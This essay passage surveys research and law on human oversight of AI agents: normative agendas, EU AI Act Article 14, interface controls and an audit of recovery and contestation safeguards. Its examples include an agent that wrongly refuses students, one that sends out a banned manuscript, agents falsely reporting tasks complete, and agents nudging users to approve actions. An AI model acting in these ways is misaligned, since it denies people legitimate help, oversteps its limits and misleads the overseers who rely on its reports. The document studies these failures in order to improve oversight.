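Baum and colleagues call this document a normative agenda. It resembles the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents, but it is also the standard for later inspections. It has four kinds of content, which for the secretary agent might look like this:

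- **Purposes:** keep the correspondence moving, and put supervision before publicity when the two conflict.
- **Limits of authority:** the agent may decline unsolicited requests from the media, but may not send unpublished manuscripts outside the group.
- **Considerations for unclear cases:** protect the group's good relations with its collaborators, and be considerate to people early in their careers.
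- **Escalation conditions:** ask the leader when the stakes are high, when a case is new, or before refusing the same student twice.

Much of the agenda comes from the leader's job, including her university's confidentiality rules and her duties to her students as their supervisor. But most of these reasons have exceptions. For example, the agent may normally turn a journalist away, but perhaps not one who is also a long-standing collaborator. Baum and colleagues expect the first agenda to be incomplete because nobody could list every exception in advance.

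They therefore describe a cycle in which the leader specifies the agenda, the agent acts, and she inspects the results and revises the agenda. On Friday she might group the week's refusals by sender and find that the agent refused eight of the 10 students. She had never needed to write down that students come first, but she now tells the agent to offer them the next free slot. She also finds that it has forwarded an unpublished manuscript half a dozen times, always to a plausible recipient, and realises that she wants a stricter rule than her university's. She may also find a question she hasn't settled, such as what to do when a student needs urgent help on the day a report to a funder is due.

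The software has to support this cycle. Baum and colleagues say it must be able to represent reasons together with their exceptions, keep a record the leader can realistically read, and apply her revisions before she next inspects the results. The readable record lets her observe the agent, and applying her revisions promptly lets her redesign its behaviour. To challenge a refusal, Baum and colleagues say, a student also needs recognised standing and the resources to object.

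They identify four ways in which the cycle can fail. The examples here are partly invented.

| Failure | Example | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: the agenda omits something it should contain | It does not mention students | The leader |
| Translation: the system can't turn the agenda into a form the agent can use | It reduces "students first, within reason" to a rule that cancels every other meeting | The provider of the system |
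| Compliance: the agent does not follow the agenda | It sends out a manuscript despite the ban | The provider |
| Inspection: nobody compares the actions with the agenda | The leader skips Friday's review, or can't make sense of the record | The leader if she skipped it, the provider if the record is unusable |

Even if the leader did everything right, Baum and colleagues think she owes an answer to a student who lost supervision. They call this strict moral answerability and base it on her earlier opportunity to take precautions. She might justify the refusals, or admit that the agenda was inadequate and explain why she couldn't have known. This gives the student someone to ask without implying that the leader deserves blame. The argument leaves open who should pay for any harm.

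### Could an agenda create an illusion of control?

An agenda, a log and a list of revisions may look like control without providing any. A university could require every group leader to file an agenda and sign a weekly report, and busy leaders could copy a template and sign without reading the log. Baum and colleagues raise this objection. They accept that their account doesn't prevent such pretence, but reply that it makes the pretence easier to identify. A genuine agenda includes reasons, a genuine inspection involves looking for patterns across many actions, and the leader has to answer for harm whether or not she completed the paperwork.

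The reply is fair but limited, because someone still has to look for the pretence, and the leader has little reason to. The university could test the arrangement by inventing a student whose requests the agent would probably refuse, then checking whether anyone at the weekly review noticed the refusals.

Inspection also takes time that many people don't have. The account covers only one person in charge of one or more agents. It does not yet cover how several managers would share an agenda, or who is accountable when agents negotiate with one another. Because the argument is philosophical, how well people write and revise agendas in practice is an open question. Baum and colleagues cite a live test of agents by Shapira and colleagues, who recorded 11 kinds of failure, including agents that reported a task as complete when it wasn't.

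Baum and colleagues doubt that current systems meet their requirements, and think organisations should delay high-risk uses of agents until systems do. Delay is a sensible default where a mistake could lose someone a job or deny them medical treatment. But if a secretary agent has narrow permissions, an imperfect agenda and a short weekly review are probably better than no agenda.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

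Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context in which people use it. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems;
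- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. If Herbert's employer followed both articles, Herbert could reject the tool's recommendation about April and would have training to help him do so. April would gain nothing she could use herself, and would have to rely on her right to an explanation under Article 86.

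Baum and colleagues argue that checking an agent for anomalies has to include looking for patterns across its actions. A stop button would not have helped the research-group leader, because none of the eight refusals on its own looked like a reason to press it. They conclude that a normative agenda could help organisations comply with Article 14. This is their own reading, and courts have not had to consider it because the article does not apply yet.

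The summer's amendment gave providers of stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 to comply, and National Law Review lists education and law enforcement among the uses affected. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and machinery. An ordinary secretary agent would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 might never apply to it.

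### Controls that agents already offer

Many agents already have controls that no law requires. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 22 systems, including Claude Code, ChatGPT Agent and several research prototypes. It found six patterns in how these systems let people follow or direct an agent.

| Pattern | What the user gets | Main weakness |
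|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning, plans and actions | She can follow each step and, in some systems, edit the plan before the agent starts | The stated reasoning may not match the real process, and too much detail is overwhelming |
| Interruption and takeover | She can pause the agent or do a step herself | It may be unclear what happens to half-finished actions |
| Watch mode | The agent requires her to supervise it on sensitive sites, such as her bank's | She may be present without paying attention |
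| The user's own rules | She can decide when the agent must ask for approval | Rules can be ambiguous, and the agent may nudge her towards approving |
| Editable memory | She can correct or delete what the agent has inferred about her | Companies can bury the option in a settings menu |
| Visible sandbox | She can see that the agent is working in an isolated environment | Few systems show whether the isolation still holds |

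An editable plan comes closest to oversight in advance. If the secretary agent's plan included sending a manuscript to a new correspondent, the leader could delete that step before the agent carried it out. This works best for a single task with a clear beginning, such as organising a conference. An agent that answers mail all day has no single plan to edit. Interrupting an agent helps only if the leader is watching or something alerts her.

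Feng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require some of these patterns, much as laws already require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. They would start with the features that companies have the least commercial reason to provide. Many developers already show an agent's plans because this makes the product easier to use, but few show whether a sandbox is still secure. The study analysed interfaces but did not test them with users, so it can't show whether people read the plans or stop an agent in time. Feng and colleagues recommend such tests because rules about interfaces can backfire.

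### Easy to trace, hard to put right

A clear record of what an AI agent did is little help to someone who needs the damage repaired. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents to see which safeguards an outsider could find in them. They were 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks.

| What the document describes | Clearly | Partly |
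|---|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 |
| Monitoring or a trace of its actions | 37 | 23 |
| A pause before actions with serious consequences | 6 | 40 |
| A check that is independent of the agent | 4 | 36 |
| A way to undo or repair an action | 2 | 38 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

The standards for a clear description were strict. Retrying a failed task did not count as recovery, because a retry wouldn't repair an effect on the outside world. A second request to the same model did not automatically count as an independent check. Only one document, a general framework for contestable AI, clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it did not describe a particular agent.

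The gap is smaller if partial descriptions count, with 60 documents describing traces, 40 recovery and 29 a way to challenge an action. The selection favoured the top of the table, since Shi and DiFranzo included only documents that showed some mechanism connecting an agent to the outside world. One person did most of the classification. Researchers who introduce a new agent have little reason to describe a complaints procedure, and companies may have safeguards that they don't publish. The audit therefore shows what outsiders can learn about agents, but it can't show how often real products lack a remedy.

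Shi and DiFranzo suggest following a single action through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. Suppose a passenger asks an agent to cancel her flight, and it cancels her whole family's flights. The log may record which command the agent sent, but her brother needs his seat back, and he may not have access to the log or even know that an agent was involved. Pausing before the cancellation to list all the affected passengers would have prevented the problem. If the airline can't restore the seats, he needs someone who can review what happened and offer compensation.

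This approach doesn't require a pause before every action. The agent could search for flights freely, but should pause before it buys or cancels one. Shi and DiFranzo propose stronger checks for actions that are harder to reverse, so that users focus their attention where it matters most. They also warn against recording everything, because detailed logs can expose the private data of customers and employees. Each person should see only the part of the record they need.

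### What each design lets people do

The designs give people quite different abilities. In this comparison, a user who merely ignores an output does not count as challenging it.

| Design | Observing | Challenging | Redesigning |
|---|---|---|---|
| More detail at quiet moments | How the system works and how she uses it | No direct help | Her settings and habits |
| Display like a road sign | Each output, in time to compare it with her own view | No direct help | None |
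| Warnings | Signs that an output may be wrong | Grounds for an objection | None |
| Separate roles for people and AI | Two independent judgements | A second opinion to cite | How the organisation divides the work |
| Practice without AI | How well she performs alone | The skill to argue with an output | How much she relies on the tool |
| Positive friction | Her own opinion before the AI influences it | No direct help | Her habits |
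| Normative agenda | Patterns across many actions | A person who must answer, if those affected have standing | The agent's instructions, after each inspection |
| Oversight under Article 14 | The system's limits and anomalies | No new right for those affected | None, though the overseer can override or stop the system |
| Controls in the agent's interface | Plans, actions and memory | No direct help | Plans, rules and memory |
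| Record linked to repair and review | Who authorised an action and what it changed | A reviewer and a possible remedy | None directly |

Most of these designs serve the person who uses the system. If the secretary agent refuses a student's request, she can't see its plan, edit its agenda or press its stop button. The most useful feature for her might be a note at the bottom of the refusal saying that an AI agent sent it, with a reference number and the address of a person who has to reconsider the request.
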